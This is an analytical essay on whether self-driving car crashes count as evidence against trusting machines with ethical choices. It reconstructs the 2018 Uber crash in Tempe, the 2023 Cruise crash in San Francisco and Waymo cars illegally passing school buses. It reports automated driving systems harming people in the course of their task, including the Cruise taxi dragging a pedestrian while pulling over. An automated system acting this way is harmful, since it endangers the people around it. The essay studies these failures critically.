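# Self-driving car failures as evidence about trusting machines with ethical choices

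## What it means to treat a car's bad decision as evidence

A self-driving car uses sensors and software to do some or all of the work of a human driver. Driverless taxis have carried passengers in parts of a few cities since 2020, and people can buy cars that steer and brake themselves while the owner watches the road. A mistake by one of these cars can kill someone in public, and investigators then examine the car's records with a scrutiny that few other kinds of software get. They did this after crashes in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 and San Francisco in 2023.

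People often argue that because a self-driving car made a terrible choice, nobody should let machines make choices that affect people's lives, whether on a road, in a hospital or in a war. The argument may be sound, but it draws a general conclusion from one event, and that conclusion follows only if several other things are true. Working out what they are takes some knowledge of how the cars drive.

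### How a car passes a cyclist

Suppose a self-driving car comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow two-way road. Its software has three jobs. Perception identifies the cyclist a few metres ahead, a parked van, and an oncoming lane that looks empty as far as the bend. Prediction estimates where each of these will be over the next few seconds. The cyclist will probably keep riding straight, though she might swing out around a drain cover. Planning chooses a path and a speed, in this case either staying behind the cyclist or pulling out to pass. Some newer systems use one large network trained to go from camera images to steering, so they may not have a separate program for each job, but they still have to do all three.

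Self-driving cars make decisions under uncertainty. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, gives the example of a car whose software is 90% confident that a pedestrian is on the pavement ahead, estimates a 70% chance that she will run into the road, and is 98% confident that its blind spot is clear. These probabilities alone cannot determine whether the car should change lanes. Somebody also has to put a number on how bad each outcome would be.

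Goodall reproduces a set of such numbers from a patent awarded to Google. In the example, a car is behind a large truck that hides the traffic light, and moving left would give it a better view at a small risk of a crash. The method multiplies the badness of each event by its probability. Hitting a pedestrian who runs into the road has a badness of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001%, for a penalty of 1. Losing the view from the camera's current position has a badness of 10 and a probability of 10%, which also gives a penalty of 1. Goodall stresses that the figures are only examples, but any planner of this type needs figures like them, and they can't be obtained by measuring the road.

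With the cyclist, the judgement concerns how much room to give her, how much delay to accept and who should bear the risk. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, built this very scene in simulation. Their planner looks for the path with the lowest total cost, roughly:

cost = w₁ × length + w₂ × jerkiness + w₃ × closeness to obstacles + w₄ × breach of traffic rules

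The designers choose the weights, w₁ to w₄. With a heavy weight on traffic rules, the car would not enter the oncoming lane, so it trailed the cyclist in stop-and-go fashion and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. The team then added a supervising program that scores the car's behaviour from 0 to 1 on behalf of three parties: a driver who wants to make progress, a cyclist who wants space and no car close behind her, and a policymaker who wants cars to stay in their own lane. Any score below 0.7 triggered a new plan, which could put less weight on the rules. This happened after 11.5 seconds, shortly after the car passed the ten seconds of close following that the driver was assumed to tolerate. The car then crossed the centre line, overtook the cyclist, and reached its goal in a total of 18 seconds.

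Suryana and colleagues regard the second run as the better balance of everyone's reasons. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) supports the opposite choice in nearly the same scene. The oncoming lane was full of traffic, and the standard planners steered out around the cyclist anyway, while the planner trained with ethical costs stayed behind her. The results are compatible because oncoming traffic makes passing more dangerous. Neither "pass" nor "stay back" is therefore the ethical setting in itself. A car with decent ethical weights can still make a terrible decision if it mistakes a busy lane for an empty one.

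A car's decision also depends on whose risk its planner counts. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, define risk as the expected severity of a collision, and point out that the same manoeuvre exposes a car's passengers and a cyclist to very different amounts of it. They ran 683 simulated scenarios with a planner that could minimise the car's own risk, other road users' risk, or the average of the two. Compared with minimising only the car's own risk, minimising the average raised the car's risk cost by 7.5% to 8.7% and cut the risk cost for each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. The exact percentages may not carry over to real streets, because these are simulation results and, in the paper's T-junction example, the other vehicles did not react to the car. Engineers do have to choose a setting, though, and they do so long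 before the car meets other road users. The planner in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) gives slightly less weight to the risk to a motor vehicle than to the same risk to a cyclist, depending on the vehicle's mass, on the grounds that heavy, fast vehicles create most of the danger on the road.

Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, thinks designers can't avoid these value judgements by training the software on how people actually drive. Human drivers tend to discriminate by age, race and income when yielding, and software that copies their driving copies that too, so the value judgement moves from the weights to the data.

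### Who is driving

Cars differ in how much of this the software does alone. SAE International's engineering standard, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), sorts systems into six levels. At Level 0, the human does everything. At Levels 1 and 2, software handles steering, speed or both, while a human driver watches the road and corrects the software. Level 3 software does all the driving in certain conditions, but a person must be ready to take over on request. Level 4 software is also limited to certain conditions, but doesn't need a person ready to take over. Level 5 software has neither limitation.

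The important distinction is between SAE Levels 2 and 3. Systems up to Level 2, such as Tesla's Autopilot and supervised Full Self-Driving, are commonly called driver assistance, though SAE uses that term only for Level 1. The human stays responsible when using them. From Level 3 up, the hardware and software form an automated driving system (ADS), which does all the driving within set limits. Once a company has fully deployed an ADS, nobody in the car has to watch the road, but a company that is still testing one may seat a person there to supervise.

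SAE's levels depend on the role the design gives the human, even if the human performs it badly. Someone who stops watching the road while Level 2 software steers is still the driver. So a crash under driver assistance is evidence about the software and the person supposed to be watching it, together. A crash with no driver on board is closer to being evidence about the software alone, but three other terms still matter.

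An operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which engineers designed a system. It can be very narrow. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that works only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. If a system drives badly in snow, it may be bad at driving in general, or someone may have used it in weather it wasn't designed for.

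Remote assistance is information or advice that a distant human gives a driverless car without steering it. In SAE's example, a car stops for an object that seems too big to drive over, and a person looks through the car's cameras, sees an empty bag, and tells the car to proceed. The automated driving system still does the driving, but a human made part of the judgement.

A minimal risk condition is the stable, stopped state that a driverless car is meant to reach when it cannot or should not go on. Despite the name, the definition doesn't guarantee minimal risk, because SAE allows the car to stop in its path as well as pull off the road, and Goodall notes that a dead stop is often unsafe on a fast road. Whether stopping lowers the risk depends on where the car is and who is near it.

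### Failures, choices and trust

A decision failure is an unsafe or wrongful action that results from how the system interpreted a scene or chose what to do, rather than from a broken part. ("Decision" here means the output of a calculation, whether or not the car deliberates.) SAE's term "system failure" covers broken parts, such as a dead radar or a faulty computing module.

In *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*, Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026) describe an invented case that shows how one bad decision can involve several kinds of failure. A car approaches a crosswalk at night, and its sensors detect something half hidden near its path. The software cannot tell whether it is a pedestrian or a stationary object, and the car responds only after nearly hitting it. The near miss depends partly on perception, which is how an engineer would classify it, and partly on how sure the software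 must be before it slows down. Choosing that setting means weighing a possible pedestrian's safety against a smooth, quick ride. Chen and colleagues add that the same event may also be a failure of governance, if the testing or reporting was inadequate.

That setting is an ethically loaded choice, meaning one that sets a person's safety or interests against another's, or against convenience, whether or not anyone notices. Most such choices are mundane. Goodall's list includes where to drive within the lane, how much room to leave a pedestrian and how closely to follow the car in front. Goodall also describes a patent for a car that moves closer to the small car when it is between a small car and a large truck, presumably because that collision would do less harm. Over millions of miles, this shifts a little risk from truck drivers to drivers of small cars, who never agreed to it.

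Dilemmas, in which every available action harms someone, are much rarer, even if the trolley problem (the philosophers' puzzle about diverting a runaway tram) has made them the best-known case. Himmelreich gives a reason to doubt that clean examples come up often. The crash has to be unavoidable, but the car needs enough control to choose whom it hits. At low speed there may be time to choose, but the passenger would probably survive hitting a wall, so the harms are unequal. At a speed that would kill the passenger, the car can hardly steer. Himmelreich does not accept rarity alone as a reason to ignore dilemmas, since rare situations do occur over enough miles and the software has to do something in them. That seems right for design, but it matters less for evidence, because nearly all failures on real roads will involve routine choices.

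Trustworthiness is whether a system deserves reliance for a given task, while trust is whether people do rely on it. People can trust a system more or less than it deserves. *Self-Driving Cars* (Borenstein, Herkert and Miller, 2017) cites an experiment in which people placed too much trust in a robot during a simulated emergency, even when it seemed to be malfunctioning. The FIA, the international motoring federation, says in its statement *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that drivers can mistake hands-free assistance for self-driving. Some then distrust it and switch it off, losing its safety benefits, while others trust it too much and pay less attention. A crash that frightens the public changes trust, but whether it should also change anyone's view of the system's trustworthiness is a separate question.

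### The four questions

Anyone who wants to get from "this car failed" to "systems like this do not deserve our reliance" has to answer four questions.

*Was it the machine's decision that failed?* A driverless taxi might hit a crate because a remote assistant mistook it for an empty bag and told the car to go on. The software would have done what its designers intended, and the bad judgement would be the assistant's. One could fairly object that this distinction is too fine, and Borenstein and colleagues insist on looking at the car as part of a larger system of people and machines. How much the mistake counts depends on what one proposes to rely on. It counts against the company's whole service, but hardly at all against machine judgement.

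*Will the failure recur?* If a car brakes hard for a stop sign on an advertising poster, the company might correct every car in its fleet that night. Himmelreich argues that one person's driving habits make little difference overall, but the way a program approaches a crosswalk is in effect a policy for every car that runs it, at every crosswalk. A flaw in the program is therefore more serious than the same flaw in one driver. A repair can spread just as widely, but only later driving will show whether it works.

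Whether a car's bad decision is a reason to prefer a human driver depends on whether the human would have done better. If a child runs out from between parked vans two metres in front of a car, too close for any driver to stop, the collision is terrible but gives no reason to prefer a human at the wheel. The also-important choice is which human to compare the car with. UN News (2026) reports that new global rules require an automated driving system to match or exceed a competent human driver. The January 2026 draft, as quoted in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026), specified a driver who is "competent and careful". That is a harder standard than the average of everyone on the road, which includes drunk and distracted drivers. The German ethics code quoted by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar,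 and Why Engineers Should Care* compares total harm instead, and would license automated systems only if they promise to reduce it. A car could meet that standard and still sometimes hit someone whom a careful driver would have avoided.

Whether a car's failure is evidence about software used for other tasks depends on what caused it. Suppose a car swerves for a drifting plastic bag, and a critic concludes that software should not help to rank patients for kidney transplants. If low sun dazzled the car's camera, the lesson probably applies only to cameras. If the designers let the software act on uncertain identifications of objects, systems unrelated to driving could well have the same fault, but someone would have to check them for it.

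Good performance needs the same scrutiny. If a driverless taxi service covers a million miles without hurting anyone, remote assistants may have made the difficult decisions, or the company may have kept its cars on wide, dry streets. A software update or a move to a new city could end the safe record. Careful human drivers might have done just as well on the same streets at the same hours. Giving cyclists plenty of room also doesn't show that a machine can choose a military target or a medical treatment.

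## Two reconstructed crashes: Tempe 2018 and San Francisco 2023

In both Tempe and San Francisco, a self-driving car hit a woman who was crossing a street on foot. Investigators used the car's own records to reconstruct each crash to within a fraction of a second. Readers can therefore follow what the software registered, predicted and did next, and judge whether the machine's decision or something else failed.

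### Tempe: the software never recognised a pedestrian

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV was driving itself north along Mill Avenue in Tempe at about 45 mph. Uber's self-driving division had fitted it with an automated driving system still in development, and a test operator sat in the driver's seat. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from the car's left, more than 100 metres from the nearest crosswalk. The road was dry and had street lighting. The car hit her at 39 mph and she died at the scene.

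In 2019, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The report gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also contains a table, simplified below, of how the software classified the pedestrian from the moment it detected her.

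| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating several times | Nowhere, or along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
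| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but now partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The car's sensors worked. Radar detected the pedestrian about 107 metres away, the lidar (a laser scanner) detected her within the next half second, and the system reported no sensor fault during the trip. The problem was in how the software used those detections to predict her path.

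Once the software had classified an object, it assigned the object a goal typical of its class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally have the goal of driving along that lane. The software then used the goal and the object's earlier positions to predict its path. But whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. It treated the woman as a new object with no known movement and predicted that she would stay where she was. If the new classification lasted a moment longer, the software relied on the goal and predicted that she would travel up the left lane, alongside the car. She was walking steadily across the road the whole time, but until 1.5 seconds before impact, none of these predictions put her in the car's path.

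The software handled an "unknown object" even worse. It assigned no goals to that class, so it treated the object as stationary and ignored it unless it was already directly in the car's path.

Classifying her as a pedestrian would have helped, but less than one would expect. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical file from the same investigation, Uber's design made no allowance for jaywalking, so the software also assigned no goal to a pedestrian who was not near a crosswalk. It could still project such a person's path from her observed speed, but only if it classified her as a pedestrian continuously, and every reclassification broke the track.

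Uber knew that people cross roads in the middle of a block. Its operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers while the cars were driving themselves, and its training course used motorised dummies to prepare operators for this. The NTSB therefore treats jaywalking as a risk the company should have anticipated and managed.

### The last 1.2 seconds

When the software detected an unknown object partly in the car's lane, 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around it to the right. Three tenths of a second later, it reclassified the object as a bicycle moving into the car's path, and the steering plan no longer worked. The situation was now an emergency, which Uber's engineers had defined as one requiring deceleration greater than 7 m/s² (about 0.71 g) or deceleration that increased faster than 5 m/s³. This rate of increase is called jerk, and limiting it makes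 a ride feel smooth.

In an emergency the system withheld braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During that second it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path, unless the operator took over first. It did not alert the operator when the second began. Uber told investigators it was worried that a system still in development would detect hazards that did not exist and make violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. The worry was reasonable, because needless hard braking makes rear-end crashes more likely, and other vehicles had run into the back of Uber's test cars 25 times in the previous 18 months while the cars were driving themselves.

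After the one-second delay, the car would brake up to the two limits if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. It would not brake hard merely to make an unavoidable impact less severe. The risk of false alarms explains this rule less well than it explains the delay, since by then the software had already spent a second checking. The operator's role explains the rule better, because Uber's design made her the main safeguard in any emergency and left the software only the cases it could resolve by itself within its normal limits.

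The idealised calculations below show how much each of these rules mattered. They use the speeds in the NTSB's table, assume the brakes respond instantly, and leave out the woman's own movement.

At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 44.6 mph (19.9 metres per second) and had about 50 metres to go. Braking that builds at 5 m/s³ takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². In that time the car would have covered about 26 metres and slowed to 15 metres per second. Stopping from there at a steady 7 m/s² takes another 16 metres. The car could therefore have stopped in about 42 metres, with some 8 metres to spare, without exceeding either limit. It could have started braking as late as roughly 2.2 seconds before impact and still stopped in time. At that point the software was still predicting that a bicycle would ride up the next lane.

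At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car had about 22 metres left and was travelling at 43.2 mph.

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| Building at 5 m/s³ towards 7 m/s² (Uber's limits at the time) | about 35 mph |
| Building at 20 m/s³ to 7 m/s² (the jerk limit Uber adopted afterwards) | about 23 mph |
| 7 m/s² at once | about 18 mph |
| 0.92 g at once (what police measured for this car on this road) | stops just short |

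The last row shouldn't be taken too literally, since a brake lag of a tenth of a second would use up the margin. But an impact at 18 mph has about a fifth of the energy of one at 39 mph, so braking could have made the collision much less severe even when it could not prevent it.

The table also suggests that the failure to predict the pedestrian's path mattered most, because it used up the time in which ordinary braking would have been enough. Action suppression, the most shocking part of the design, appears to have mattered less. If Uber had removed only the one-second delay, the car would still not have braked hard, because braking within its limits could no longer prevent the collision. If Uber had also let the car brake to soften the impact, it would have hit her only about 4 mph more slowly. Raising the jerk limit as well would have cut the impact speed by about another 12 mph.

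### Would anything else have done better in Tempe?

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians. Uber had arranged for it to switch off whenever the automated driving system was on, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk. Its system would have started to brake 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided her in 17 of them, usually because the slower car gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at under 10 mph. The simulation was the manufacturer's own and assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British test centre, also repeated the scene on a closed course with a moving dummy. A standard car of the same model either missed the dummy or slowed a great deal before hitting it.

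A human driver would probably have done better too. NTSB investigators found that the road was straight and bright enough to give an attentive driver 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start to respond.

On this evidence, Uber's software made a bad decision that a careful human, or the simpler software already installed in the car, would probably have avoided. The Tempe crash counts heavily against one program still in development and the company that put it on a public road, but it doesn't show that no machine could have handled the scene.

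Uber changed the program before it resumed testing in December 2018. The new version kept an object's tracking history after reclassifying it, treated crossing mid-block as a possible goal, dropped action suppression and braked hard even if it could only soften a collision. Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a version from September 2018 and reported that it would have recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and stopped in time. This is weak evidence that the program had improved generally, because the crash had prompted the changes. Uber also saw no rise in false alarms after removing action suppression, which is more informative, although by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop.

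### San Francisco: before the taxi hit her

The second crash involved an empty driverless taxi. Its operator, Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, had been carrying paying passengers in San Francisco for more than a year. After the crash, Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical cause, and filed a redacted copy of the analysis with a state regulator (Cruise, 2024). In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) rearranged the same material into a single timeline and drew harsher conclusions.

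At 9.29 pm on 2 October 2023 the taxi was waiting at a red light, with a human-driven Nissan in the lane to its left. The light turned green and both cars set off across the junction. A woman then stepped into the crosswalk on the far side, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked across the taxi's lane and into the Nissan's, where she stopped because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

The taxi's software had been tracking her for half a minute and had correctly classified her as a pedestrian. It predicted that she would clear the taxi's lane before the taxi arrived, so the taxi kept accelerating. During the 2.6 seconds she spent in its lane, the taxi sped up from about 5.5 mph to 13.5 mph. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down.

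The taxi's prediction was right, and many human drivers also pull away from a light while someone is still clearing the far side. But Koopman argues that relying on a prediction of the likely outcome, even a correct one, leaves little time to react to an unlikely one. If the pedestrian had noticed the Nissan and run back the way she came, the taxi would have been accelerating towards her.

About 4.8 seconds before the taxi hit the woman, its predictions for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between the two. The taxi did not respond because, as Exponent explains, its software checked whether either of them would cross the taxi's path, but not whether they might hit each other. The Nissan struck her at nearly 22 mph without braking, carried her on its bonnet and roof, and threw her into the taxi's lane. The taxi's software began to lose track of her within a second of that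 first impact. The taxi braked only a quarter of a second before it reached her, in response to something unidentified in the road ahead, and hit her at 18.6 mph.

Exponent calculates that braking could have prevented the Cruise car from hitting the pedestrian if the software had requested it at least 0.78 seconds before contact, which was when she landed in the lane. Exponent also concludes that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit her. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the calculation, because the Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. If the software had braked then, or even a second and a half later, the car should have had room to stop.

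Exponent also concludes that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided her. This is slightly more convincing. A driver reacting to the Nissan hitting her would have had about 2.1 seconds to reach the brake. Exponent gives 2 to 3 seconds as the typical response time to an unexpected hazard at night, so only the quickest drivers would have reached it in time.

Koopman objects that Exponent keeps changing its standard of comparison. The firm accepts the taxi's acceleration because the software was confident of its prediction, which is a standard for a superior machine, then excuses the late braking because a human could not have reacted in time. The objection seems fair, since companies often promote self-driving cars as seeing more and reacting faster than people, and here the car braked late even though its sensors detected everything.

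### San Francisco: after the taxi hit her

The taxi ran over the woman with its left front wheel and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started again and drove forward roughly 20 feet (6 metres), at up to 7.7 mph, with her trapped underneath. The case would be much less well known if the taxi had stayed where it first stopped.

Exponent traces this to a mistake about where the taxi had hit her. The software located an impact by using the tracked positions of nearby objects just before contact. The woman was lying so close to the front of the car that its bodywork hid all of her from the lidar except a raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and classified the frontal collision as a side collision.

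Cruise's engineers had assigned different responses to different types of collision. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, after which the car would have stayed put. The supposed side collision triggered a milder response, which was to stop in the outermost lane, out of the way of traffic. The taxi was already in that lane, but the digital map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software determined that the car still had to move over.

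Changes in classification, which did so much harm in Tempe, made no difference at this stage because the software treated anything that wasn't a vehicle as a possible person. It misjudged the pedestrian's position and responded as it would have to a known pedestrian at the side of the car.

A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software detected them briefly but did not classify them. One wheel started to spin as her body resisted the car's movement. The software registered the mismatch between the wheels as a fault and stopped the car, without recognising that anyone was there. Cruise's engineers found that the manoeuvre could otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

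On this part of the crash, Exponent has no doubt that an alert human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without finding out what. A remote worker might also have prevented the taxi from driving on. Cruise's remote assistance centre connected to it within about five seconds of the impact, and staff could see and hear what was happening, but the taxi was already pulling over.

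The taxi was heading for a stop known as a minimal risk condition. Koopman argues that a car should not move towards one until everyone nearby has been located, including anyone underneath it. Moving out of traffic lowers the risk of another crash if the car has detected what is around and beneath it. But if the car has just hit something and lost track of it, staying still is nearly always safer, even if the car blocks the street until somebody has looked.

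### The reply that a human driver started it

On the night of the crash and for some time afterwards, Cruise said that the Nissan's driver had caused it. The driver had hit a pedestrian without braking and then fled. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that reviewed Cruise's conduct, agreed that the crash would never have occurred without the driver's actions.

On the evidence above, the first contact between the taxi and the woman gives little reason to replace the software with a human driver. The human driver in the next lane had a clear view of her and did far worse than the taxi.

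The reply does not extend to the dragging, which had more than one necessary cause. The woman would not have been on the ground without the Nissan, but she would have stayed where she was when the taxi stopped if not for its mistake about the side impact. That second cause lay entirely with the taxi. The public record does not clearly separate the injuries from each stage. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said the pullover increased the risk of further injury and may have caused it, while Koopman thinks it undoubtedly made her injuries much worse.

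The reply is also wrong about what people need from a driver. Other people's bad driving is a normal part of traffic, so a car that drives well only when everyone else does is not safe. Engineers can plan for any case where the car has hit something and can no longer tell where it is, without imagining how the thing got there. This is true even if, as some Cruise staff felt, nobody could have been expected to plan for the exact sequence that sent a pedestrian flying over from the next lane.

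One can make the same reply about Tempe, where the NTSB lists the woman's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs among the contributing factors. The reply has the same limits there, because her choice to cross explains why she was in the road but not why the software expected her to ride away up the left lane.

### What the engineers had already decided

Months before each crash, people had already decided much of what looks like a terrible choice the machine made in the moment.

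In Tempe, the software itself produced the series of wrong classifications and predictions and the plan to steer around an unknown object. Engineers had designed it to discard an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object, and to assign no goal to pedestrians away from crosswalks. They had also limited how hard and how quickly the car could brake, made it wait one second in an emergency, and kept it from braking hard if that would only make a collision less severe. They had switched off Volvo's system as well. From 1.2 seconds before impact, when the software finally predicted a collision, it did what its designers intended.

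The San Francisco taxi's software identified the wrong location for the impact and incorrectly determined that the car had not yet reached the outermost lane. Before the crash, people had decided that the car would respond less cautiously to a side impact than to a frontal one and could move again after hitting something without waiting for remote assistance. The map error also predated the crash. Koopman suspects that public anger about stalled taxis blocking San Francisco's streets pushed the designers towards clearing the road quickly.

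Some of the taxi's behaviour fits neither description. Its predictions came from a model that Cruise had trained on data, so no engineer wrote a rule that made it speed up towards a woman in a crosswalk. But engineers did choose to let the car act on such predictions, and they decided how cautious it should be.

The advance decisions include the most ethically loaded choices in either case. Action suppression set the danger and discomfort of needless braking against the safety of anyone who really was in the road. The pullover rule set the flow of traffic, and the risk of a second crash, against the safety of a person close to the car. There was a case for each rule across all the situations it covered, and each did great harm in a situation where the software had misread the scene. (Whether that amounts to a failure of moral judgement is a separate argument.)

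Engineers built whatever judgement a machine has, and either kind of fault is a reason for a pedestrian not to rely on the car. But the two faults are evidence of different things. If a program faithfully carries out a bad rule, the evidence is mainly about the people who wrote the rule and the tests that failed to catch it, and a better rule may be easy to write. If a program can't tell where a person is when she is touching its bumper, the evidence is about the limits of its sensors and software, which new rules will not remove. Both crashes involved both kinds of fault. Uber could have fixed most of its part with better rules, and did so within months. Cruise could have prevented the dragging with a rule to stay still after any collision, but its software would still have been wrong about where the woman was.

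### What Cruise told the regulators

By the morning after the crash, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the taxi had dragged the woman. Staff met several government agencies that day. According to the Quinn Emanuel review in Cruise's filing, they played or tried to play the full video, but connection problems probably disrupted it in three meetings, where staff did not point out the dragging. They did discuss the dragging with the city's transport, police and fire officials, who saw the video without trouble. Journalists saw a version that left out the dragging. The company's first written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, also left it out.

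California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Cruise then halted its driving nationwide, and its chief executive and nine staff members were among those who left by the end of the year. NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million for incomplete reporting, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* (2024). The review had found no proof that Cruise's staff meant to mislead regulators, but the company later resolved a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to influence its investigation and agreed to pay $500,000, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

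These facts affect how far one can trust the reconstruction, though they are not evidence about the taxi's software. The company that supplied the data and paid for the analysis had a strong interest in the result. Koopman advises readers to assume that both the legal and the technical report present Cruise as favorably as possible. That makes the findings against Cruise, such as the one about what an alert human would have done, more credible than those that excuse it. The Tempe investigation was independent, but it also relied on data from Uber.

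### A causal chain is not a frequency

A good reconstruction can establish how one event led to another in a crash, which crash statistics alone can't do. It can show that the software changed an object's label at a certain moment, that its prediction changed with the label, and that a different rule would have given the car time to stop. But because a reconstruction starts from a crash, it can't show how often the same software met the same kind of situation and no one was hurt.

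Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash and had regularly met jaywalkers. The software may have mishandled many of them without a crash because an operator braked or the pedestrian stepped back. Or it may have tracked nearly all of them without trouble and failed only with a woman pushing a bicycle in the dark. The timeline of one crash fits both possibilities, so it can't show whether the software failed with jaywalkers often or rarely.

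Cruise said the woman in San Francisco was the first pedestrian hurt in a crash with one of its cars in more than five million miles. At 95% confidence, one event in five million miles is compatible with a true rate between about one per million miles and one per 200 million. Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash* quotes Cruise's estimate that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. That tenfold range must rest on assumptions about traffic that could not come from reconstructing this crash.

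A causal chain does show that a fault is built in. Every Cruise car running the same software would have tended to make the same error about a person lying low in front of it, so the company recalled the software in all 950 vehicles. NHTSA also investigated how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, covering this crash, one other crash and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. The other three cases bear on whether Cruise's cars were generally unsafe around pedestrians, but they don't show that any other car had misclassified a frontal impact as a side one.

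Both programs have ended. Uber never resumed testing in Arizona and agreed in December 2020 to sell its self-driving division to Aurora, a competitor. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business in December 2024 and moved what remained into its work on driver assistance. Nobody will learn how either program would have performed over another hundred million miles, so evidence about whether driverless cars repeat their mistakes has to come from fleets still on the road.

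## Driverless taxis near schools, 2025–2026

One of those fleets belongs to Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and had expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta by late 2025, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). Between May 2025 and March 2026, school officials in Atlanta and Austin recorded more than 30 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses. None of the cars hit anyone. Unlike the Tempe and San Francisco cases, these show how a company's software behaves when the same situation keeps coming up, before and after a repair.

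Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The stop arm is a folding stop sign on the driver's side, and it means children may be crossing the road.

### Atlanta, Austin and the first repair

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached the right side of a stopped school bus from a side street. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reports that the car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus and drove away along its left side, passing close to students who were getting off and then passing the extended stop arm. Waymo said, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, that the bus was blocking a driveway the car was leaving, that the lights and stop sign weren't visible, and that the car kept a safe distance from the children.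 This may explain why the car set off, but it explains less well why the car continued past the stop arm after rounding the bus.

NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after a video of the incident spread. The regulator noted that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week and thought similar incidents had very likely already happened. They had in Atlanta, where the school district counted six between May and 11 November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025).

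The record from Austin is fuller because the school district planned to have stop-arm cameras on all 551 of its buses that year, up from about 300 (Fox 7 Austin, *All Austin ISD buses will have stop-arm cameras for 2025-26 school year*). NewsNation, CBS News, School Transportation News and The Texas Tribune (2026) published the district's running total on different dates.

| Date | Waymo violations in Austin since August 2025 |
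|---|---|
| Late October 2025 | 12 |
| 20 November 2025 | 19 |
| 1 December 2025 | 20 |
| Mid-January 2026 | 24 |
| Early March 2026 | 25 |

The district's lawyers wrote to Waymo on 29 October, asking it to pay $2,100 in unpaid fines and take immediate action. Waymo replied on 5 November that it had updated its software. Nine days later, on South First Street, a Waymo car stopped as a student crossed in front of it, then accelerated past the bus while the student was still in the road.

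On 20 November the district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5.20 to 9.30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo declined. Four days later, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, NHTSA's head of defect investigations (Topka, 2025) asked the company whether it had stopped or planned to stop operating at those hours, and whether it would file a recall.

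Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. The filing did not change any of the cars, because Waymo had finished updating their software on 17 November.

### What the recall covered

Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its cars to avoid holding up certain vehicles, including public buses and school buses. In August 2025 it released software with a new method of predicting other road users' intentions. Using the new predictions, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and moved off to avoid blocking it.

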